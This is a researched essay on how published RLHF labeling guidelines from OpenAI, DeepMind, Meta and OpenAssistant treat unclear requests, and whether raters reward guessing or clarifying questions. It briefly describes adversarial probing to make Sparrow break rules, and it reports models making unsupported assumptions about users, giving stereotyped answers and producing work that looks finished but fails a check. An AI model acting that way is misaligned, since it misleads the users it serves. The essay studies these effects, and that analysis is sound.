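# How published labeling guidelines from InstructGPT onward handle underspecified prompts

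## Rater instructions and underspecified requests

Developers train AI assistants partly on the judgments of human raters, whom some companies call labelers or annotators. Raters write example answers to users' requests and pick the best of several answers from a model. Most are paid, and some are volunteers. Labeling guidelines are their written instructions on what counts as a good answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote guidelines for InstructGPT, a family of models it announced in January 2022. DeepMind, Meta and the volunteer project OpenAssistant wrote their own over the next year and a half.

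People often make requests without enough detail to show which answer they want. A rater then has to decide whether a good assistant would work out the probable meaning and answer, or ask for clarification. Guidelines differ on this, and some have no rule for it, but the raters' decisions become training data either way.

### From written rules to a trained model

GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) outlines the remedy, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first wrote demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate. They then made preference comparisons, choosing the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which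 answer the raters would prefer, then adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored well on the reward model.

When several raters judge the same answers, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, before training the reward model on them. Coyne (2026) lists this step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, though short descriptions of RLHF tend to omit it. If three raters prefer an answer that guesses what the user meant and two prefer one that asks for clarification, a majority label records only the preference for guessing.

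Little of a rater's reasoning survives the next step either. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained the reward model to make this quantity small for every comparison:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the rater chose, y₂ the answer the rater rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two answers score the same, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is two points behind, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. Meta added a margin that grows with the strength of the rater's preference. But the formula has no term for the reason behind the preference, so a rater who picks a guess over a question because the guess has neater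 paragraphs has the same effect on the reward model as a rater who approves of guessing.

The comparison is also limited by the answers raters are given. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be right, only better than the alternatives shown. A rule that favors questions therefore has no effect when both answers guess. Meta drew both answers from its own models, so a question could win only if a model had produced one. OpenAssistant, a project run by LAION, at first had volunteers rank answers written by other volunteers, according to LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers*, so the supply of questions depended on how willing the writers were to ask them.

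### Three kinds of underspecified prompt

An underspecified prompt leaves out information needed to determine which answer the user wants. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) say that such a prompt leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. Their description concerns the long prompts that software developers write, but it fits one-line requests just as well.

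Such omissions are ordinary. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and looked at the cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information missing from the first. The addition was the scope of the question (such as a period or population) in 45% of the 176, the exact technical term in 37%, and the user's preferences about the answer in 33%, with some overlap. These figures are a poor basis for a general rate because they cover only three people and only questions they chose to reword. They do show that prompts can lack different kinds of information, which matters to raters because the kind affects how much harm a wrong guess does.

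The prompt "Tell me about Mercury" is complete, but it could refer to the planet, the metal or the Roman god, and each has its own full answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) classifies this as identity ambiguity and gives the example "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share. In its sample of 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, 575 were labeled "ambiguous", and these were split into 2,460 more specific questions, an average of more than four each.

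"Write a birthday message for Sam" has one reading, but it omits Sam's age, Sam's relation to the user, and whether the tone should be fond or funny. A usable draft is possible without these details. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first define a query as ambiguous if it has more than one valid solution. By that definition, the birthday request would be as ambiguous as a request can be, since the number of acceptable messages has no limit. They then revise the definition to account for which specifications the user cares about, and allow any reasonable assumption about the rest. A user who only wants something pleasant to put in a card has almost no such specifications.

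"Convert 50,000 to dollars" doesn't name a starting currency. Fifty thousand yen is a few hundred US dollars, while fifty thousand pounds is more than fifty thousand, so an answer in between would not be useful. In the classification of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), this would count as a missing necessary component, because the verb "convert" needs something to convert from. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a problem underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible value for the answer. Its degree is the smallest number of further facts that would always settle the answer. The conversion has degree one if "dollars" means US dollars, and degree two if the user might be Canadian or Australian. The exchange rate doesn't add to the degree, because an assistant can look it up. Asking once may therefore not be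 enough. In logic problems with two missing facts, the models that Huang and colleagues tested underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it.

Experiments can also distinguish requests like the birthday message from requests like the currency conversion. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from tasks and ran AI agents on the incomplete versions. They call a gap benign if the agents reliably fill it in, divergent if the outcome varies from run to run, and outcome-critical if every run fails. On one set of tool-use tasks, all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could solve within three tries when given full instructions, deleting a single piece of information cut its success rate to 44.7%. Giving it a tool to question a simulated user recovered 23.7 percentage points. Such failures are easy to miss because the work can look finished,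 as could a wrong answer to the currency question. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents that worked without a necessary constraint finished slightly more tasks than agents with complete instructions, but every finished run failed the check on that constraint.

Researchers define "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information and classify requests like the one about Mercury as "semantic ambiguity"; Huang and colleagues also separate the two. Using "underspecification" for both is more convenient for labeling guidelines, since a rule for "unclear" requests will usually have to cover both.

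Context determines which kind of request each of the three is. After ten messages about a holiday in Tokyo, the 50,000 is in yen and nothing is missing. After a question about thermometers, Mercury is the metal. Context can also make a seemingly optional detail essential. If Sam has just been widowed, a cheerful all-purpose message may be worse than none.

### What a guideline can ask of raters

A guideline may have raters favor answers that infer intent, meaning they address the request the user most likely meant, even when the wording leaves it unclear. It may have raters penalize guessing, marking an answer down if it relies on an assumption the conversation doesn't support. Or it may have them credit clarifying questions, so that asking for the missing information, either before answering or instead of answering, counts as a good response to an unclear request.

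| Request | Infer intent | Penalize guessing | Credit asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about Mercury" | Favor an account of the planet, if that is the likeliest reading | Mark down an account of the planet alone | Accept "The planet, the metal or the god?" |
| "Write a birthday message for Sam" | Favor a short, warm, general message | Mark down invented facts, such as an age or a shared childhood | Accept a question about who Sam is |
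| "Convert 50,000 to dollars" | Favor the likeliest currency, with almost nothing to go on | Mark down any figure that depends on a currency the user never named | Accept "From which currency?" |

The rules are compatible for the birthday message. The assistant can infer the user's intent without making unsupported assumptions by writing a general message that invents no details, and it can offer to personalize it. There is also some evidence that inference is a reasonable policy for gaps like this. Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts and found that in 41.1% of cases, models still met the missing requirement in at least 98% of outputs. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances, such as a weather warning in travel advice. So models do well with conventions that most users share, and much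 worse with facts specific to the case.

Another compromise for the Mercury prompt is to give two sentences to each reading and let the user pick, which avoids guessing without making the user wait. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) develops this idea by having a model return interpretations, each paired with an answer, and suggests that in practice the best design would offer the interpretations as options and leave room for a free reply. Whether a rater would count such a reply as inferring, asking or neither depends on the guideline's wording. Under a guideline with only the infer-intent rule, a rater might even rank it below a plain article on the planet, since most people who type the prompt probably mean the planet.

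For the currency conversion, an instruction to answer the most likely request conflicts directly with an instruction to penalize guessing. The first favors a reply that assumes some currency, perhaps the euro, and the second penalizes that same reply. It is also unclear how to rate a reply that begins "Assuming you mean euros", which still rests on an unsupported assumption but lets the user see and correct it. A guideline that penalizes guessing without mentioning this case leaves raters to disagree about it.

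A guideline can penalize guessing without crediting asking, or the reverse. A rater who has only the penalty knows that the euro figure is bad, but has no basis for ranking a good question above a flat refusal. If the guideline only credits asking, the rater may consider both the question and the euro figure good, and then has to choose between them without guidance. Crediting asking without limit would also reward an assistant for interrogating the user who wanted a two-line birthday message for a card.

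Dutta and colleagues tested how instructions about ambiguity affected OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who knew which answer was wanted. With no such instruction, the model made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When told to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, it made 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. The share of conversations free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions fell from 31.8% to 24.6%. A more careful instruction, which the researchers refined on examples of both kinds of mistake, raised it to 39.5%. These instructions were given to a finished model, not to raters, so the figures cannot be applied to training, but they suggest that a rule for asking needs to specify when to ask.

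### Silence, and rules that cover one task only

A document may also contain no rule for unclear requests. Raters then fall back on whatever general standard they have, usually helpfulness, but they can disagree about whether a reply such as "From which currency?" is helpful or a way of not answering. What they should do depends on their role, a question Coyne raises about rating in general. If raters are there to extend the developer's judgment to new cases, the missing rule is a gap, and they should try to imagine what the developer would want. If the developer has given them authority to decide as representatives of the public, the omission may be deliberate. Coyne finds that developers seldom make clear which role they intend.

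Raters may have been given a rule on unclear requests even if the published document does not contain one. OpenAI says its researchers guided raters through written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversation, and only the written instructions leave a text for others to read. Much of the written material is also private. Lambert describes the instructions that developers agree with data vendors as intricate documents full of corner cases, and reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

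A published rule may apply to only some of the raters, because writing prompts, writing answers and comparing answers are separate tasks, often with separate instructions. LAION's *Guidelines* for OpenAssistant instruct volunteers who write the assistant's replies to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. The section on ranking replies has no such rule, though volunteers are to rank replies by how well they adhere to "the guidelines", which may or may not be meant to include the section on writing replies. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind had raters for the dialogue agent Sparrow choose the best reply in one task and judge whether the agent had broken a particular rule in another. They trained separate reward models on the two sets of judgments. A rule about guessing in the second task would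 not have guided raters' choice of reply in the first.

A rule about asking for clarification can fail if demonstration writers and raters apply it differently. Given "Convert 50,000 to dollars", the writers might ask which currency is meant while the raters reward a quick figure. The assistant would then learn to ask, and later learn that asking scores badly. Instructions for writing prompts can weaken the rule at an earlier stage. LAION told volunteers not to write prompts without a clear request, which is a sensible way to keep rubbish out of a dataset. Applied strictly, though, this would also exclude prompts like the currency request, so the writers of replies would have few occasions to ask for clarification. In Meta's procedure, the same rater wrote the prompt and chose between the answers. A rater who typed "Tell me about Mercury" with the planet in mind may not notice that the request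 was unclear.

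## OpenAI's labeler instructions for InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI built InstructGPT because GPT-3 often failed to do what customers asked. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) relays an example from Jan Leike, one of the researchers. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well produce similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. Leike's colleague Long Ouyang wanted language models to work like assistants, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), a write-up of a talk by Ouyang.

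The moon-landing request is clear and complete, but GPT-3 continued the text instead of answering. Some of what OpenAI wrote about following a user's "intention" concerns this basic failure, so it is easy to read more into the word than OpenAI meant.

### Stated and unstated intentions

Researchers wrote about users' intentions before InstructGPT. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) posed the problem of creating agents that act "in accordance with the user's intentions", and observed that users may have only an implicit understanding of the goal. The InstructGPT researchers applied the idea to written requests. They wrote in their 2022 paper that, to be helpful, a model "should follow instructions, but also infer intention". Chalkidis (2025) quotes this line in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of how developers document their training.

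OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) distinguishes explicit intent, which the instruction states, from implicit intent, such as truthfulness, fairness and safety. Nearly every user wants those three things whatever the request, so they don't help a model decide whether "mercury" means the planet or the metal, or which currency an amount of 50,000 is in.

"Infer intention" is closer to the problem of missing details, but it can also be read narrowly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), from a later project outside OpenAI, similarly defines helpfulness as following instructions and deducing intent from "a few-shot prompt or another interpretable pattern". A few-shot prompt gives some worked examples and leaves the last one unfinished. If a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the pattern shows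 that the model should translate the fourth. "Convert 50,000 to dollars" has no such pattern to indicate the original currency. For prompts whose intention is unclear or ambiguous, the 2023 project relied on its raters' judgment.

The InstructGPT researchers described their general framework as similar to the one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues wrote that a helpful AI should clearly attempt the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and ask relevant follow-up questions "when more information is required". They did not specify how to tell required information from information that would merely be nice to have. Amanda Askell also co-authored the InstructGPT paper. Its sentence about helpfulness mentions inference but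 not questions, though one sentence is too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI had dropped the idea of asking them.

### The raters and their task

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Chalkidis reports that 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, that three-quarters were under 35, and that 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

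The researchers screened applicants partly on how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. They checked whether applicants flagged the same sensitive content and ranked answers in the same order, and they graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Coyne describes a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. None of these tests specifically covered unclear requests. An applicant who preferred clarifying questions more than the researchers did could have scored lower on the ranking test, but only if the answers being ranked included clarifying questions.

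Most of the prompts came from customers, who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Chalkidis attributes comparisons on about 41,000 prompts to customers and on about 10,000 to the raters, and finds it unclear how customers could have compared answers without guidelines. OpenAI's announcement suggests, more simply, that customers supplied the prompts and raters compared the answers. If so, for about four prompts in five, raters were judging answers to a stranger's request and had to work out the intention from the text.

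For each prompt, a rater saw four to nine answers. The rater gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and filled in a short form on whether it followed the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice, expressed moral judgment, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content. Chalkidis lists no item for an answer that assumed something the user hadn't said, or for one that should have been a question. The rater then ranked the answers from best to worst, and OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

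To train the reward model, OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. If nine answers to the currency request included eight guesses and one question, only eight of the 36 pairs would compare the question with a guess. The other 28 would compare one guess with another. OpenAI also dropped ties, so if a rater ranked "From which currency?" equal to a euro figure, that comparison would not have been used in training. The researchers reported no special use of the form, so even a note that an answer had failed to follow the instruction may have had no effect beyond the ranking.

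### What is confirmed about unclear requests

The researchers wrote the instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes them as saying they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and treats InstructGPT as an example of raters extending the developer's judgment.

OpenAI released a final version of the instructions. Coyne and Chalkidis both quote extensively from the InstructGPT paper, but neither quotes a rule for unclear requests. It is therefore unconfirmed whether OpenAI told raters to credit a clarifying question or to mark down an answer that assumed too much. The full instructions may settle both points.

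Coyne does quote one general line, which told raters to evaluate answers "to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". He calls it underspecified because raters can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of those words. The criticism seems fair for the sentence alone, though the chat room and the feedback on examples must have narrowed the options. Ryan Lowe, another of the researchers, acknowledged that some latitude remained when he said in a podcast from the software company Arize that raters ranked answers according to a set of instructions "and their interpretation of their instructions".

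Going only by the confirmed wording, the birthday message for Sam is an easy case because a general message with no invented details is both helpful and truthful. For "Tell me about Mercury", inferring the user's intention favors an article on the planet, and nothing in the quoted lines counts against leaving out the metal and the god.

The currency request is hard because a rater trying to infer the intention can rely only on a sense of what people usually mean, and raters and customers may differ on that. A rater in Manila might think first of pesos, and a customer in Berlin of euros. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of RLHF, since raters may not be able to infer reliably what users want. The confirmed lines give the rater no particular reason to prefer or reject a clarifying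 question.

### Helpfulness first

The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Chalkidis quotes both instructions and finds no order of priorities in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and later models.

Whether raters put helpfulness or truthfulness first matters for answers that are pleasing but partly invented. Suppose a birthday message congratulates Sam on turning 40, though the user never mentioned Sam's age. A rater who puts helpfulness first may prefer it to a plain message because it sounds personal, while one who puts truthfulness first has reason to mark it down. The reward model learned from judgments that put helpfulness first, and the final evaluation could measure the effect of that training but not change it.

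The change of order would have less effect on the other two requests than one might expect, because a wrong guess about what someone meant need not contain a false statement. The researchers measured truthfulness by "whether the model's statements about the world are true". By that measure, a correct conversion of 50,000 euros is truthful even if the user meant yen, and so is an accurate article on the wrong Mercury. Whether raters reward such a guess depends mostly on whether they find it helpful.

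Herlihy and colleagues argue that a rater who judges one reply at a time may find an attempt at an answer more helpful than a question, even when the attempt is wrong, because the benefit of the question comes only in the next turn. Suppose, for example, that the chance the user meant euros is p, and that the right figure is worth 1 and anything else 0. Judged as a complete reply, the euro figure is worth p on average and the question is worth 0, so the rater prefers the guess even if p is one in ten. A rater who looks ahead would value the question at 1 − c, where c is the value the user loses by having to take an extra turn, and would prefer the question whenever p is less than 1 − c.

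That second comparison assumes that a wrong guess is worthless. If the user would notice and correct the mistake, and doing so also subtracts c, the guess is worth p + (1 − p)(1 − c), which is never less than the value of asking, 1 − c. Guessing first would then be better. The case for asking depends on wrong guesses that go unnoticed or do damage before anyone corrects them. That is much more likely with a bare dollar figure than with an answer that begins "Assuming you mean euros." Under a rule that puts helpfulness first, raters have to think of this difference themselves.

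Herlihy and colleagues' argument about raters is a conjecture, since their experiments tested models rather than raters. They found that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, mostly answered directly no matter how much information a request lacked. A preference for guesses among raters could explain this, but so could other parts of training. OpenAI compared its original raters with new ones who had produced no training data, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But GPT-3 may not attempt the task at all, so this agreement doesn't show much about how either group would rank a guess against a clarifying question. OpenAI conceded that it needed more work on inputs "where humans disagree about the desired behavior".

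Andresen's write-up lists inappropriate hedging among InstructGPT's faults, along with made-up facts, particularly when a question rested on a false premise. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote that its current models "usually guess what the user intended" when a query was ambiguous, though ideally they would ask clarifying questions (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection, and had mixed the InstructGPT data with new conversations.

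By then, at least, OpenAI wanted its models to ask clarifying questions, but its training had not achieved this. The cause could be the instructions, how raters applied them, or a shortage of such questions among the answers they ranked. Another possible cause is the preference for longer, more comprehensive-looking answers among trainers, which OpenAI partly blames for ChatGPT's wordiness in the same post. A rater with that preference would probably have ranked "From which currency?" low whatever the instructions were.

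## DeepMind's Sparrow rules, September 2022

Two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, DeepMind published the rules it had used to train Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. One rule mentions clarifying questions, unlike any of the confirmed lines from OpenAI's instructions. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept, and calls the rules "preliminary".

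### One rule at a time

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these goals into 23 rules. Twelve concern harm, such as threats, stereotypes and pretending to be human. Seven concern correctness and four concern helpfulness. They drew the harm rules from existing work on harmful language, and the helpfulness rules from mistakes that an early version of the agent often made. They did not try to make the list complete.

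Each rule had to be short and make sense by itself, because raters considered the rules separately. In the main rule task, adversarial probing, a rater saw one rule and tried to steer a conversation to make the agent break it. The same rater then judged the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". For training, the researchers reduced the scale to "break" and "follow" and discarded the "unsure" ratings. This probably removed some of the most interesting cases for unclear requests, since a rater might be unsure whether a reply like "Assuming you mean euros" breaks a rule.

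Narrow rules made raters more consistent. The researchers had two raters independently judge the same conversations against the specific harm rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.53 for whether the agent had broken any of the specific rules and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one. The comparison covered only harm, so it doesn't show whether raters agreed about when an agent should ask a question.

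### The rules that bear on unclear requests

"Stay on topic", one of the four helpfulness rules, requires the agent's statements to fit the conversation "by providing relevant information or asking clarifying questions if the user is unclear". A rater can therefore cite this rule to accept "From which currency?" as a good reply. Because of the "or", a reply that only gives relevant information also satisfies the rule, even when the user is unclear. OpenAssistant later set a stricter rule, telling volunteers to ask.

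Sparrow's correctness rules include "No assumptions about user", which forbids the agent to assume things about the user and limits it to conclusions "supported by the dialogue". This rule covers guesses about the user, but not every guess about what a request means. For example, an agent that takes "Mercury" to mean the planet has assumed nothing about the user's age, home or job. In a conversation that Glaese and colleagues published for other reasons, the agent clearly broke this rule. A user asked about divorce lawyers, and the agent offered a search link for Birmingham, Alabama, although the user had never mentioned a location.

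Any interpretation is arguably an assumption about the user, since it attributes a wish to them. The researchers seem to have come close to this view in a discussion they reprint. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, and Sparrow later remarked that the user was looking for a man. One researcher objected that the reply assumed the user was female. Another answered that it assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said. The first agreed, and a third then found a different fault with the reply. So the researchers were willing to count a wish as something the agent might assume, and they needed a discussion to settle a fairly mild case, whereas raters in the probing task judged alone.

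The third relevant rule, "be receptive", is another helpfulness rule: "The agent must clearly address the queries from the user." It contains no exception for unclear queries. For "Convert 50,000 to dollars", a literal reading of the three rules gives roughly these verdicts:

| Reply | Stay on topic | No assumptions about user | Be receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare figure that assumes pounds | Follows | Probably breaks | Follows |
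| "Assuming you mean pounds", then a figure | Follows | Doubtful | Follows |
| "From which currency?" | Follows | Follows | Doubtful |
| "I can't answer that" | Breaks | Follows | Breaks |

"No assumptions about user" and "be receptive" conflict here. Giving the figure addresses the query but relies on something the user never said, while asking the question avoids the assumption but leaves the query unanswered for now. A rater who knew all the rules could resolve the conflict with "stay on topic", under which a clarifying question is a proper response, but a rater who sees only "be receptive" does not see that exception. This is a drawback of writing rules that stand alone, since an exception in one does not carry over to the others.

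Sparrow's rules give raters a reason to rank a clarifying question above a refusal. Both responses avoid assumptions, so a penalty for guessing alone would not distinguish them, but the refusal breaks the two helpfulness rules.

### Violation rates from hostile conversations

Glaese and colleagues report how many ratings they collected for each rule and how often raters found a violation:

| Rule | Ratings | Violation rate |
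|---|---|---|
| Stay on topic | 850 | 0.25 |
| No assumptions about user | 1,260 | 0.25 |
| Be receptive | 914 | 0.26 |

Many of the ratings come from probing, in which the rater was trying to produce the violation, so the figures don't show that Sparrow made unsupported assumptions in a quarter of its ordinary conversations. They also include some conversations without a hostile purpose, and they pool many models from different stages of the project. The figures can't be used to compare the rules either. If two rules both have a figure of 0.25, the agents may have been equally weak on both, or raters may have found one of them easier to attack.

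The published rate for "stay on topic" also combines different failures. An agent breaks the rule if it wanders from the subject, and perhaps if it gives an irrelevant answer when it should have asked what the user meant.

In Sparrow's best-known result, raters could make the finished agent break a rule in only 8% of conversations. That test used the first 18 rules on the list, which include "no assumptions about user" but not "stay on topic" or "be receptive", so it doesn't show whether the finished agent asked clarifying questions when it should have.

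### Choosing the best reply

In a separate task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next statements. DeepMind describes this as asking participants which answer "they like the most". The paper's picture of the rating screen begins with a request to select the best next statement, followed by the note "[instructions continue]". The paper's description of this task does not mention ambiguity, but the omitted instructions may have covered it, as may the tutorial, in which raters worked through five to ten examples and saw the researchers' preferred answers. Many of these raters had never done either of the rule tasks, and the researchers suggest that such raters may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

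Excluding ties, raters agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. Random choices would agree about a third of the time, so the raters shared some standard, but Glaese and colleagues call the agreement "fairly low". They do not report whether raters disagreed more about unclear requests.

Other features of the task affected how a clarifying question would fare. Each of the 32,405 comparisons in the largest set offered four replies, two of which the model wrote after a web search, each based on a single short extract from a web page. Given an extract about the planet Mercury, the model would likely answer about the planet, so most clarifying questions probably had to come from the other two replies. Nearly a third of all the comparisons came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quoted evidence. GopherCite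 could not handle follow-ups, so a clarifying question from it would have been of little use.

In the new conversations, a model also wrote the user's side, and raters picked the best of its statements. A clarifying question is useful when it brings out something the user already has in mind. If a model wrote "Convert 50,000 to dollars", there was no intended currency, so the rater could not discover that a guess was wrong. The prompt for the simulated user described clarification in the other direction, with the user asking follow-up questions to clarify Sparrow's answers.

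Unlike in a plain ranking, raters could mark every reply as low quality. The researchers then trained the reward model as though raters had preferred an imaginary reply with a score of zero. A rater who saw four unsupported dollar figures could therefore lower the scores of all four, even when none of the replies asked a clarifying question. Whether raters used the option this way would depend on instructions that DeepMind did not publish.

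### How little one rule weighs

The rule reward model received a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed the rule. Its input therefore included the words "asking clarifying questions if the user is unclear", so this method keeps more of the guideline's wording than preference training does.

To train Sparrow, the researchers combined the rule scores with those from the preference model as follows:

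R(s | c) = P(s | c) + (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(s | c) − (βT + γI)

Here s is Sparrow's reply and c is the conversation so far. P is the preference score, Rᵢ is the score for following rule i, and n is the number of rules. DeepMind first normalized the preference and rule scores to put them on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average. T is the length of the reply, and I is 1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. The constant β, which sets the penalty for length, is small, while γ, which sets the penalty for a wrong format, is large.

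With 23 rules, improving the score on one of them by a standard deviation raises the reward by 1/23, or about 0.04, the same as a rise of 0.04 standard deviations in the preference score. Suppose "From which currency?" scores one standard deviation higher than the bare figure on "no assumptions about user" and the same on every other rule. If raters prefer the figure by just a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure still gets the higher reward. If the question also scores one standard deviation lower on "be receptive", the rules give it no advantage.

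An unusually clear violation could matter more. When nearly all replies follow a rule, their scores differ little, and one bad reply may be ten standard deviations below the average. That would lower its reward by 10/23, or about 0.43, if the researchers normalized each rule separately, as the formula suggests. But a guess about a currency is rarely so clear a violation. The length penalty slightly favors a clarifying question because it is so short. It also favors a bare figure over one that begins "Assuming you mean pounds", which slightly discourages the more honest way of guessing.

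The timing of the reward also put questions at a disadvantage. Sparrow received the whole reward for a reply as soon as it finished that reply. Training continued some conversations, with Sparrow also playing the user, but a question never received any of the reward for a good later answer it had made possible. The reward for a question could reflect that later benefit only if the reward models had already learned to predict it, much as Herlihy and colleagues' raters would have to look a turn ahead.

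The best version of Sparrow used the scores again when talking to users. It wrote eight candidate replies, four of them after searching, and showed the one with the highest value of

σ(P − P̄) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

where P̄ is the average preference score, each Rᵢ is now the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i, and σ is the same function as in Meta's formula. Lowering one of 23 probabilities from 1 to 0.1 reduces the second factor by only about 10%. For a reply with an average preference score, a gain of 0.21 points in that score would make up the loss. So at this stage, too, a modest preference for guessing could outweigh a rule that the reply almost certainly broke.

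DeepMind chose to weight the rules equally, and the researchers point out that a developer can change the weights after collecting the data. DeepMind could have made "stay on topic" count five times as much without new ratings. But that would have given more weight to the whole rule, including the part that allows relevant information in place of a question.

### What the prompt demonstrated

Sparrow also learned from a prompt, a sample conversation that the researchers wrote by hand and placed before the real one. In the version for an agent with search, a user asks for today's weather. The agent explains that it doesn't know where the user is and asks for a location. When the user answers London, it searches and reports a cloudy day with a high of 16 degrees. As with the currency request, the agent can't answer until the user supplies one more fact.

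Elsewhere in the same conversation, the user asks who "Raleigh" was, and the agent infers which person they mean. That is now the usual spelling of the Elizabethan explorer's name, but the agent has just explained Rayleigh scattering, which makes the sky blue, so it searches for "Rayleigh" and describes the British Nobel laureate. When asked which sport to do in hot weather, it says the answer depends on the user's fitness and preferences but passes on some suggestions from an article anyway. In a shorter prompt, written for the agent without search, the agent again asks for information. The user asks it to guess whom they might want to marry, and it first asks about their interests.

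These examples come closer to a workable policy than the rules do, because Sparrow's response in them depends on what information is missing. Sparrow asks for clarification when it cannot proceed, relies on the conversation when that settles the meaning, and gives a qualified answer when many answers would do. But the researchers gave the prompt containing these examples to the model, and there is no indication that raters ever saw it. The prompt could lead the model to include some clarifying questions among the replies that raters compared, but it could not make raters choose them.

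### Fewer admissions of ignorance after training

The closest thing to a test of how Sparrow handles missing information was a study of social bias using BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, each with a few sentences of context. For the ambiguous questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "I don't know". One might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone.

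Glaese and colleagues compared the model before reinforcement learning, when only its prompt guided it, with the model afterward. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65%, mainly because the trained model answered "I don't know" much less often. Its wrong answers also tended to follow the stereotype. The average bias score, where zero is even-handed and one is always stereotyped, rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

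This result cannot be attributed to the rules, although it looks as if training rewarded guessing in a system whose rules told it to draw only supported conclusions. The researchers changed several things at once between the two models: they trained on replies that raters preferred, added rewards for both preferences and rules, included hostile conversations, and penalized length. They did not report BBQ results with the rules removed. The rule "no assumptions about user" also does not clearly apply to a grandfather in a story, who isn't the user.

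Preference training is a plausible cause. In another experiment, the researchers found that training on preference scores alone made raters like the replies much more, but also made the agent break more rules. However, that experiment measured rule-breaking under attack, so a similar effect on BBQ is only a guess. The BBQ test conditions were also unusual. The researchers showed the model five solved examples before each question, because without them the starting model declined to answer every question. BBQ also doesn't let the model ask clarifying questions, so an agent could have become worse at admitting ignorance there without becoming worse at asking users for details.

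The sample conversations show mixed results. When a user asked when women got the right to vote, without naming a country, Sparrow replied that it varied by country and gave a rough period instead of guessing the country or asking which one. When asked what the lines on "your palm" mean, it took "your" literally and answered that it had no body. This misreading may have happened because so much of its training concerned not pretending to have a body. That rule had 2,571 ratings, about three times as many as "stay on topic".

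### Mercury, Sam and the 50,000

For "Tell me about Mercury", an article on the planet passes all three rules on the usual reading because it provides relevant information, assumes nothing about the user's circumstances, and addresses the query. Asking "The planet, the metal or the god?" is equally acceptable under "stay on topic", so the choice depends on raters' preferences, which the published instructions don't cover. In practice, the outcome could depend on which web page the search returned.

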